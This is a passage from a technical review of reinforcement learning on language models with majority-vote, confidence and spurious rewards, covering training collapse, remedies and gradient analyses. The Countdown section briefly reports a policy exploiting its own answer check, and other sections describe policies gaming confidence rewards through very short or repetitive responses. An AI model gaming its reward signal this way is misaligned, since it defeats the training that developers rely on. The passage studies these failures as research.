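He and colleagues conclude that the share converges geometrically to 1. This holds only if the anchor of the KL penalty moves with the policy, which their main text doesn't assume. If the anchor stayed at the starting policy, every update would have the same solution, and the share would stop at 0.64. The choice of anchor matters less at the KL weights developers use. With a fixed anchor and $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is $e^{25}$, and the share would stop about two parts in 100 billion short of 1 (ignoring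 GRPO's rescaling of rewards). Most of the experiments have no KL penalty, so the moving anchor is best read as representing the limited size of each update.

The theorem also assumes only that the share grows at every step. A share that went from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875 would grow forever and never pass 0.50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each real update covers at least a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the full update. The shortfall $1 - p$ then shrinks at each step by at least the fraction

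$$\eta f(p), \qquad f(p) = \frac{(\alpha - 1)p}{1 + (\alpha - 1)p}, \qquad \alpha = e^{1/\beta}$$

One inequality in the proof points the wrong way because it uses the largest value of $f$ where it needs the smallest. This is easy to fix. Since $f$ grows with $p$, its smallest value is its starting value, which is 0.41 for $p = 0.40$ and $\beta = 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the shortfall then shrinks by at least 4.1% per step, so it goes to zero. The theorem's rate of 63% per step for $\beta = 1$ holds only for full updates. With $\eta = 0.1$, the shortfall eventually shrinks by 6.3% per step.

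Finally, the majority answer must stay the same throughout training. He and colleagues checked this on four problems, using 1,024 rollouts for each vote. None of the leading answers lost its lead, and their shares rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. In an ordinary group of eight rollouts, an answer with a 7% share would often lose the vote, so the majority answer would change much more often in the early steps.

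Even with these repairs, sharpening does not explain why a policy would answer 1 to every problem. In the limit, the policy always gives its original majority answer, so its accuracy equals that of the original vote, which is usually higher than that of single responses. This explains why wrong majorities become permanent and why progress stops. For accuracy to collapse, updates on one problem have to change the answers to others, which the theorem leaves out because it treats each problem separately.

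Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that shared parameters contribute to collapse. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, computed the majority votes, and made 1,024 updates on this fixed data. The vote reward reached 1, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. Because the pseudo-labels never changed, the result shows that collapse can happen even when the majority vote doesn't drift.

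### Settings that delay collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with GRPO, using 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Training on majority votes matched or exceeded training on gold answers on the three competition benchmarks before accuracy fell. They then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Effect on training with votes |
|---|---|
| Number of rollouts | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but not within one pass over the data with 8 or fewer |
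| Problems per update | Collapse within 20 steps when the trainer split each batch into 64 successive updates; most stable with a single update |
| Sampling temperature | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8; longer-lasting but with a lower peak at 1.2 |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with noisier training |

Splitting the batch hurts training because the later updates use rewards from an earlier version of the policy. Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

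They also compared the vote with four rewards based on the policy's confidence. All of these sharpen the policy, but the runs failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |
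| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The last three failures follow from the reward formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens gets a probability reward of 0.37 and one of 500 tokens gets 0.007, so the shorter response gets about 56 times the reward. Averaging log-probabilities can instead reward added length. If a response of 300 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.30 and the policy adds 300 tokens of worthless repetition at −0.01, the average rises to about −0.16. A vote on final answers doesn't directly reward a change in response length, which may be why it lasted longer.

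He and colleagues tested whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces them by training 25 copies of the model, each on a different MATH-500 problem. They used the trajectory-level entropy reward, so the result concerns confidence more directly than votes. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct.

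How soon training collapses also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but for a 1.5B model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout training. Larger models did not always last longer, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version.

He et al. suggest using the step at which a model collapses under majority-vote training to choose models for training on gold answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from gold answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the gold rewards, so finding it requires gold answers, although they describe the test as needing none.

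### Small sets of problems

If collapse depends on what the model learns from one problem carrying over to others, a small training set might be safer. He et al. trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Training directly on 40 AMC problems was also stable, which helps explain the steady gains reported for TTRL.

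Their explanation is that a small set changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A factor of two seems small to explain the difference between never collapsing and always collapsing. Shafayat and colleagues explain it more simply. With only a few problems, the rollouts soon all agree on the answer to each one, so every advantage is 0 and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree.

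Under either explanation, training can still lower accuracy on problems in the set whose majority answers are wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet the majority answer's average share of the votes rose towards 1, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. When the same model trained on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, its accuracy on them fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

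Small training sets protected less against collapse when the reward was confidence rather than majority votes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed when trained with an entropy reward on either AIME set or on the 83 AMC problems, but it did not collapse on these sets with a majority-vote reward.

### Wrong majorities and sampling noise

For problems with two possible answers, the same paper separates two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The policy may be more likely to produce the wrong answer, in which case the vote would be wrong even with unlimited rollouts. Or the correct answer may be more likely, but the wrong one wins by chance in the sampled rollouts.

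Let $\rho$ be the probability that one rollout is correct, and let $B$ be 1 if the policy favours the wrong answer ($\rho < 0.5$) and 0 otherwise. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote of $m$ rollouts differs from the answer the policy favours. The probability $U$ of a wrong pseudo-label is then

$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 0.5)^2}$$

When the policy favours the correct answer, $U = V$, and sampling noise causes all the errors. When it favours the wrong answer, $U = 1 - V$, and the label can be right only through sampling noise.

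With 64 rollouts and $\rho = 0.7$, the exponent is $-128 \times 0.04 = -5.12$, so the vote is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. With eight rollouts at the same $\rho$, it would be wrong about 13% of the time if the trainer broke ties at random. With 64 rollouts and $\rho = 0.3$, the same calculation as in the first case shows that the vote is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. More rollouts therefore reduce random errors in the vote, but they don't correct it when the model usually answers wrongly.

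This also limits what training can achieve. The paper's bound on the trained policy's error includes the share of problems with a wrong majority, and this term does not shrink with more rollouts or more problems. The bound holds for one update from a fixed policy. Over many updates, sharpening moves $\rho$ further from 0.5 on whichever side it is already on, so the two analyses together predict that problems with $\rho$ near 0.5 will move to one side early and stay there.

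The split may also explain why two experiments on the number of rollouts disagree. He and colleagues found that more rollouts brought collapse sooner. The other paper tried votes of 16, 32 and 64 rollouts on AMC, using a mathematics model that was right 47% of the time at the start, and found that larger votes gave steadier progress. A larger vote more reliably picks the policy's most likely answer, which helps on a small set where that answer is often right and hurts on a large, hard one. The experiments also differ in that the AMC runs used the same number of examples per update whatever the size of the vote, while He and colleagues trained on all the rollouts.

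### The window in which correct answers vanish

A correct answer in the minority is lost gradually. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked individual problems while three models trained on votes. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at first but almost none by the last third of training. Problems that reached this state seldom recovered.

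The paper's warning sign is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. It is high while answers compete for the majority and falls once the votes settle, before accuracy visibly drops. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of responses while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had fallen. The flip rate can be computed without gold answers, but for the same reason, a fall doesn't show whether the policy has settled on the right answer or a wrong one.

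The paper classes 21.6% of problems across three models and two benchmarks as degraded by training and only 0.7% as newly learned. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the figures are 53.8% and 0.2%. Yet that model's average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which is hard to reconcile with more than half the problems getting worse unless most of the losses were small. With the training method from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels*, the same model still solved about 90% of the problems that its first votes had answered correctly. The paper's evidence for the order of events is therefore more convincing than its count of damaged problems.

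### How much exploration prevents collapse

If correct answers vanish because the policy concentrates too much, a trainer could reward it with a bonus for keeping its answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large this bonus has to be. They use "exploration" for any training term that keeps probability spread over many answers.

Their simplest model has one problem with $n$ possible answers, and answer $i$ has probability $p_i$. The reward for an answer is the probability that another rollout agrees with it. A second term, of strength $c$, pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. The push on answer $i$ is

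$$p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

Suppose one answer leads with share $M$ and the others divide the rest equally. Setting the push on the leader to zero and cancelling the common factor gives

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\, M(1 - M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M = 0.5$, so a leader can survive only if $c$ is at most $n/(4(n-1))$. Equal probabilities are stable only if $c$ is above $1/n$. With ten answers, this gives three regimes:

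| Strength $c$ | Where the policy settles |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One answer dominates, almost always the one that led at the start |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | It depends on the starting shares |
| Above 0.28 | All ten answers are equally probable |

At $c = 0.2$, for example, the equation has solutions 0.24 and 0.76. A leading answer that starts below 24% loses its lead, and one that starts above 24% settles at 76%. Preventing collapse therefore takes the least effort early in training. Above the upper boundary, the policy no longer favors any answer, so it is useless for answering questions.

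In this model, a higher sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy collapses. A KL penalty helps partly, because it pulls the policy back towards its starting point. This agrees with the short delays that He and colleagues found for both. However, the boundaries depend on the reward, so a penalty strength tuned for one reward can fail with another. For majority votes in groups of 16, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77.

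Hwang and Hwang also studied a bonus for rare answers, equal to $c$ times $-\log$ of the answer's share of the group. Suppose seven of eight rollouts agree. The eighth gets 1 less in vote reward than each of the others but $c \log 7$ more in bonus, so its total is higher if $c$ is above $1/\log 7 \approx 0.51$. This holds if the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The division makes the gap in vote reward about three times larger, so a bonus added afterwards must also be about three times larger to undo such a collapse.

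The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, one answer had become dominant on 66% to 79% of the problems that started without a dominant answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this share to at most 2%, while adding it after the division left the share at 62% to 77%.

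Adding the bonus before the division made single answers less accurate. They were right 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training, so the bonus prevented nearly all of the gain from voting. However, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without the bonus. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, on a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one.

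### Remedies that train more cautiously

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with gold answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that step, accuracy on the three competition benchmarks was also close to its best. However, this method needs some gold answers and doesn't help the policy improve past its peak.

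They also had the untrained model vote once on every problem and then trained against these fixed pseudo-labels. Training stayed stable and worked about as well as it did with a new vote at every step. He et al. also fixed the labels in the experiment that ended at zero accuracy, but they reused the old rollouts as well. Fixed labels seem to help only if the policy keeps producing new responses for the trainer to score.

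Another option is to train only on easy problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of DAPO problems with the largest initial majorities, accuracy did not collapse in three passes and roughly matched the accuracy from training on the whole set with gold answers. The average vote reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from. They acknowledge that accuracy might still collapse with longer training.

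*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* reduces the influence of narrow votes. Its method pairs rollouts that match the vote with rollouts that don't, and trains on the pairs with online DPO. When a vote is narrow, the method gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks the same way as the vote, which makes the updates smaller. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the end of training.

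| Training | AMC | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
| Entropy reward | Collapsed | 56.5% | 46.4% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 44.8% | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| Votes on two phrasings (Co-Reward) | 41.0% | 69.6% | Collapsed |
| Reweighted pairs | 45.8% | 73.3% | 64.7% |

The paper reports that reweighting matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it was better in 18 and tied in 4. Every method collapsed in the other 2, which were both on AIME 2025 with models that had solved less than 1% of it before training. A large majority shows only that another vote would probably give the same answer, so the method cannot detect when most of the sampled answers are the same wrong answer.

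It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights on the pairs. DPO here measures the policy's preferences relative to the policy that produced the rollouts. The two policies are identical at the start of each update, so all the pairs start with equal weight.

The paper on the extinction window proposes a more selective method, TTRL-Guard. It lowers the rewards on problems with a high flip rate and gives a small reward to answers other than the most common one if they have at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems that were once contested but have since settled. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 24.1% on AIME 2025 with TTRL-Guard and 15.6% with TTRL, a difference of two or three problems out of 30. The gains on the other three benchmarks were between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

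### Remedies that add a second view

Co-Reward takes a vote on both the original problem and a rephrased version, and rewards agreement with both votes. This should catch mistakes that depend on the wording, but it can't catch a misunderstanding that persists after rephrasing, because the same policy answers both versions.

In the 30 comparisons above, Co-Reward beat ordinary TTRL only twice, both times on MMLU-Pro mathematics. It scored 71.0% to TTRL's 65.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and 35.8% with a Llama model that collapsed under TTRL. A competing method's developers ran these tests, so better settings for Co-Reward might narrow the difference.

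CoVerRL trains a verifier alongside the policy. The verifier provides a different kind of evidence about an answer, because checking a solution is a different task from writing one. In the paper on the extinction window, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 27.6% accuracy over four benchmarks with CoVerRL, compared with 24.1% with TTRL. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 43.3% with CoVerRL and 42.3% with TTRL.

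### Remedies that bring in outside evidence

None of these methods can detect that a stable, popular answer is wrong without evidence other than its popularity. For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. One example is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. He et al. had the policy check each of its own Countdown expressions against the rules and the target instead of counting votes, so it could reject a wrong expression even if most rollouts produced it.

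Accuracy kept improving, and both models that He and colleagues trained did better than with an entropy reward. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% to more than 80%. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, which they attribute to the policy exploiting the check, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The check still depended on how well the policy could carry it out. The base version of the model succeeded with one of two checking prompts and failed with the other. Using a program to check answers would remove this dependence, and the paper on the extinction window cites variants of TTRL that verify answers with external tools.

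Evidence from outside the policy can also help without further training. Hwang and Hwang used a process reward model, a separate model that scores the steps of a solution, to select the best of 32 samples for each problem. The selected answer was correct for 52.6% of problems after ordinary training on votes, 56.9% after training with the bonus for rare answers, and 60.3% when the samples came from the untrained policy.

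## Why training on wrong votes can still help

Training on majority votes can correct the policy's wrong majority answers on problems it never trained on. On a single problem, though, the vote only returns the policy's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, rewarding it should make it even more common, according to the sharpening argument.

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 problems in the hardest level of MATH-500, with 64 samples for each. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 problems, and after training 13 of those 66 (19.7%) had a correct majority. Drawing new samples alone corrected only 7.3% of wrong majorities. Only three of the 134 problems closely matched a training problem, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems.

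### One update, many problems

GRPO changes the policy's parameters once for a whole batch of problems. Each problem contributes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the change that its rollouts call for. The update $G$ is the sum over the $B$ problems in the batch:

$$g_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i), \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

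Here $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of rollout $j$ on problem $i$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that raises that rollout's log-probability fastest. Votes and gold answers produce the same gradient on problems where the majority is correct, so the two updates differ only in the terms for problems where the majority is wrong.

Training on a problem has little influence on how the policy answers that same problem. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on it. In the first training batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the problems they analysed. They estimate that the update based on majority votes still moved the policy towards the gold answer on 82% of these, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

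### Shrinkage and misdirection

This helps only if the wrong labels don't add up to a strong push of their own. To check, Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - s)\, G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $s$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that votes fail to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which moves the parameters somewhere the gold update would not. If $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

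$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1 - s}{\sqrt{(1 - s)^2 + R^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Suppose that with gold answers every problem contributes one unit east, and that a quarter of the problems have a wrong vote, each of which adds an error of two units at right angles to east. If all the errors point north, 25 of them add up to 50 units. If the errors are also at right angles to each other, which is possible in a model with billions of parameters, the combined length of 25 errors is $2\sqrt{25} = 10$ units by Pythagoras's theorem.

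| Problems in the batch | Length of gold update | Errors in unrelated directions | Cosine | Errors in one direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.995 | 50 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.99995 | 5,000 | 0.89 |

The error rate is 25% in every row. Unrelated errors grow with the square root of the batch size, so they become negligible compared with the gold update as the batch grows, while errors that share a direction grow as fast as the gold update.

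Real gradients are only partly aligned. For $B$ vectors with typical length $\ell$ and average pairwise alignment $\rho$, the length of the sum follows

$$\Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \Big\|^2 = B\ell^2 \big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

The length grows as $\sqrt{B}$ when $\rho = 0$. When $\rho$ is positive, it grows roughly linearly once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$. For the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on problems with a correct majority, so $1/\rho$ is about 45 problems. The errors from votes had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as gradients from a random reward. At 256 problems per step, the gold signal therefore accumulates while most of the errors cancel.

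### Comparing vote and gold updates

Wilson and colleagues compressed each rollout's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stored it. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could change the weights in that sum to calculate how any reward would affect the update from the same rollouts.

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different problems. Across five models, the cosine between gold updates from separate halves of the problems ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. A vote update can't be expected to do better, so they corrected for this variation:

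$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

$X$ is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between the two gold updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between the two vote updates. The ratio $X / \sqrt{YZ}$ estimates the cosine between the vote and gold updates for an unlimited number of problems. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is $0.834 / \sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}$, or about 0.997. The estimates for all five Qwen and Llama models were between 0.997 and 1.013, where values above 1 are sampling error. The least certain estimate has an interval that starts at 0.92, so the angle between the two updates could be as large as 23 degrees.

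The main calculation leaves out problems on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, because gold answers give no update there. Votes often do give an update when all the rollouts are wrong, since wrong rollouts can have different answers. Including these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base lowered the corrected cosine only to 0.985 but raised the misdirection $R$ in a single batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

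### Twelve rewards on the same rollouts

If the direction of errors matters more than their number, two rewards with the same error rate could produce very different updates. The table compares rewards on the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, 30% flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.036 |
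| Gold, 10% flipped by a length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by a length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Match with the answer of one random rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Preference model | Not comparable | 0.982 |
| Confidence, adjusted for length | Not comparable | 0.969 |
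| Confidence | Not comparable | 0.902 |
| Length | Not comparable | −0.415 |

Random flips leave the direction intact for a simple reason. If each gold reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its average becomes $(1 - 2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the average update is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. At 30% flips it is 40% as long and points the same way. (This ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

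The length rule marks the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. Its errors favour shorter responses on every problem, so they add up. At 30%, the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

The preference model and the confidence rewards also favour certain kinds of response on every problem. Their shortfalls are small here but depend on the policy. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, length-adjusted confidence reached only 0.76 and 0.79.

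How these rewards rank depends on the coherence of their errors, the size of those errors, and any part of them that opposes the gold update. The preference model's errors had an alignment of 0.054, compared with 0.014 for length, yet the preference model had a far better cosine.

### From one update to a long run

Wilson and colleagues measured the preference model's cosine of 0.982 on a first update, using rollouts from an untrained policy. It corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, or a sideways push 0.19 times as strong as the push towards correct answers. As an invented example, if the sideways push stayed the same while the policy learned most of what it could, and the useful push shrank to a tenth of its initial strength, the cosine would fall to 0.47. This pattern would fit the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, and drift in the policy's responses would probably lower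 the cosine further. The measurement was also made on mathematics, so it is weak evidence about preference models for essays or advice.

Vote errors were tracked through part of a run, and by step 20 misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24 of the gold update's length. However, the errors at different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030 over steps 3 to 11, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold. Their sum therefore grew a little faster than if their directions had been unrelated, but more slowly than the gold signal.

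Training on gold answers still produced a better policy. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.845 with gold answers, but only to 0.772 with votes. The accuracy of single answers differed less, rising 26.2 points with gold answers and 23.7 with votes. In a comparison at step 10, doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly narrow the gap. A larger batch should cancel more of the errors, so something other than errors misdirecting each update probably causes the gap. Wilson and colleagues do not identify it.

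Their training evidence comes from one model, with two runs per reward. They also measured raw gradients, but the optimiser rescales each parameter's change, so the actual update could point in a different direction.

Other training runs suggest that the error rate matters too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier work overestimated how well training tolerates wrong labels, because some of the labels counted as wrong were correct. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training on a model's own wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Randomly flipping rewards sometimes did harm too. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

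The age of the labels may explain part of the difference. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the policy's rollouts with the untrained model's majority answers. These old labels were right on 33% of problems and produced only 63% of the gold update, while fresh votes were right on 35% and produced 98%. This seems to conflict with the results of Shafayat and colleagues, whose fixed labels worked about as well as fresh votes over a whole run. The explanation may be that old labels produce smaller updates in nearly the right direction, so training just needs more steps.

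### Can this account explain collapse?

Errors that cancel early in training may stop cancelling later if the policy develops a habit that doesn't depend on the problem, as the policy that learned to answer 1 to every problem did. As such a habit spreads, it produces the majority answer on many problems at once, and the resulting updates all reinforce it. This could turn gradual sharpening into collapse.

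This reconciliation is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues did not measure coherence in a run that collapsed. Their run covered 5,120 problems in 20 steps, while accuracy in the run by Shafayat and colleagues began to fall after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The runs differ more in the number of updates, which was about 40 for Wilson and colleagues and at least 400 for Shafayat and colleagues.

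Some of He and colleagues' results fit this account. Training collapsed when they split each batch into many small updates, which left almost no other problems to cancel an error, and when they reused one set of votes, which made the same errors recur. Outdated rewards could also explain both collapses. Training on very small sets remained stable, which fits less well because these sets also repeat the same problems, but the updates may stop before the errors can accumulate.

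Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* that errors become more harmful as training continues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic, and the errors in its self-assigned rewards increased quickly, mostly because it rewarded wrong answers. In a controlled comparison at the same error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Pooling answers from several models reduced the problem and brought performance to within 3.6% of training on gold answers, presumably because the models did not all make the same mistakes.

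### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A different explanation for the success of votes is that some models improve under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five rewards for 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct answer | 29.1 |
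| Vote | The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the marked box | 13.8 |

The random reward contains no information about correctness, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from gold answers. The spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the Qwen model, gold answers had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

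Random rewards can change a policy in a useful way because GRPO's clipping rule can make them strengthen what the policy already tends to do. The average advantage is zero, but clipping can favor increases in a token's probability over decreases. Once the probability has moved more than 20% from its value at sampling, the rule blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that bring it back. A token sampled at probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. A token sampled at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, which it can never reach, so on balance its probability rises.

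One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to write Python code while reasoning, although the model could not run it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. Much of the gain therefore required no training. Without clipping, random rewards gave no consistent improvement.

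*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping. It attributes the gains to the model's initial accuracy, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce.

### Memorised problems

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model completed any problem word for word on a benchmark published after the Qwen model's release.

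Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained on 700 of each kind. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains at most, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

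But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards and tested them on newly generated word problems. For a checkpoint saved shortly after the start of a late stage of pretraining on selected data, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, with average changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from this stage.

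In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the answer format and the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A policy that improves without seeing any questions has probably learned to present answers better or to use skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial.

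These results weaken the evidence from Wilson and colleagues' training runs more than the evidence from their gradient measurements. Random rewards produce updates with no average direction before clipping takes effect, so they can't explain why vote and gold updates agree. But Wilson and colleagues didn't train a policy on random rewards, so random rewards could also have produced part of the improvement on the 66 problems with wrong majorities. They also tested a Qwen3 model on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 series.

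### Models that learn from weak rewards

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority votes as rewards on several models and subjects. Only models with extra pretraining in mathematics improved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not, although Wilson and colleagues had measured a corrected cosine of 0.997 for it. A good direction at the start is therefore not enough for training to succeed.

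Rahman and colleagues found that the models that failed often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. These models also quickly learned to match the training labels, including wrong ones. Further training fixed this in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which learned from votes after more pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The same pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not work.

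### The control a new proxy needs

A developer who proposes a new proxy should repeat the training run with a random reward, keeping the model, prompts, number of rollouts and optimiser settings the same. A second control should reward only the format. *Checking the Checkers* recommends both controls, along with using more than one model family and test problems newer than the models. Using more than one family matters because 44 of the 46 training studies it reviewed used Qwen. Each reward also needs several runs because, as Mao and colleagues' results show, one lucky run with random rewards can look like a success.

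The untrained model also needs a fair test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Without gold answers, a developer can still do the random-reward run and add one with the preferences reversed, but an evaluator independent of the proxy has to compare the results.

The choice of baseline can change how much votes appear to help. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, training on votes achieved 93% of the gain from gold answers when measured from the untrained model, but 74% when measured from the run with random rewards.

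## Voting on free text, where no two answers match

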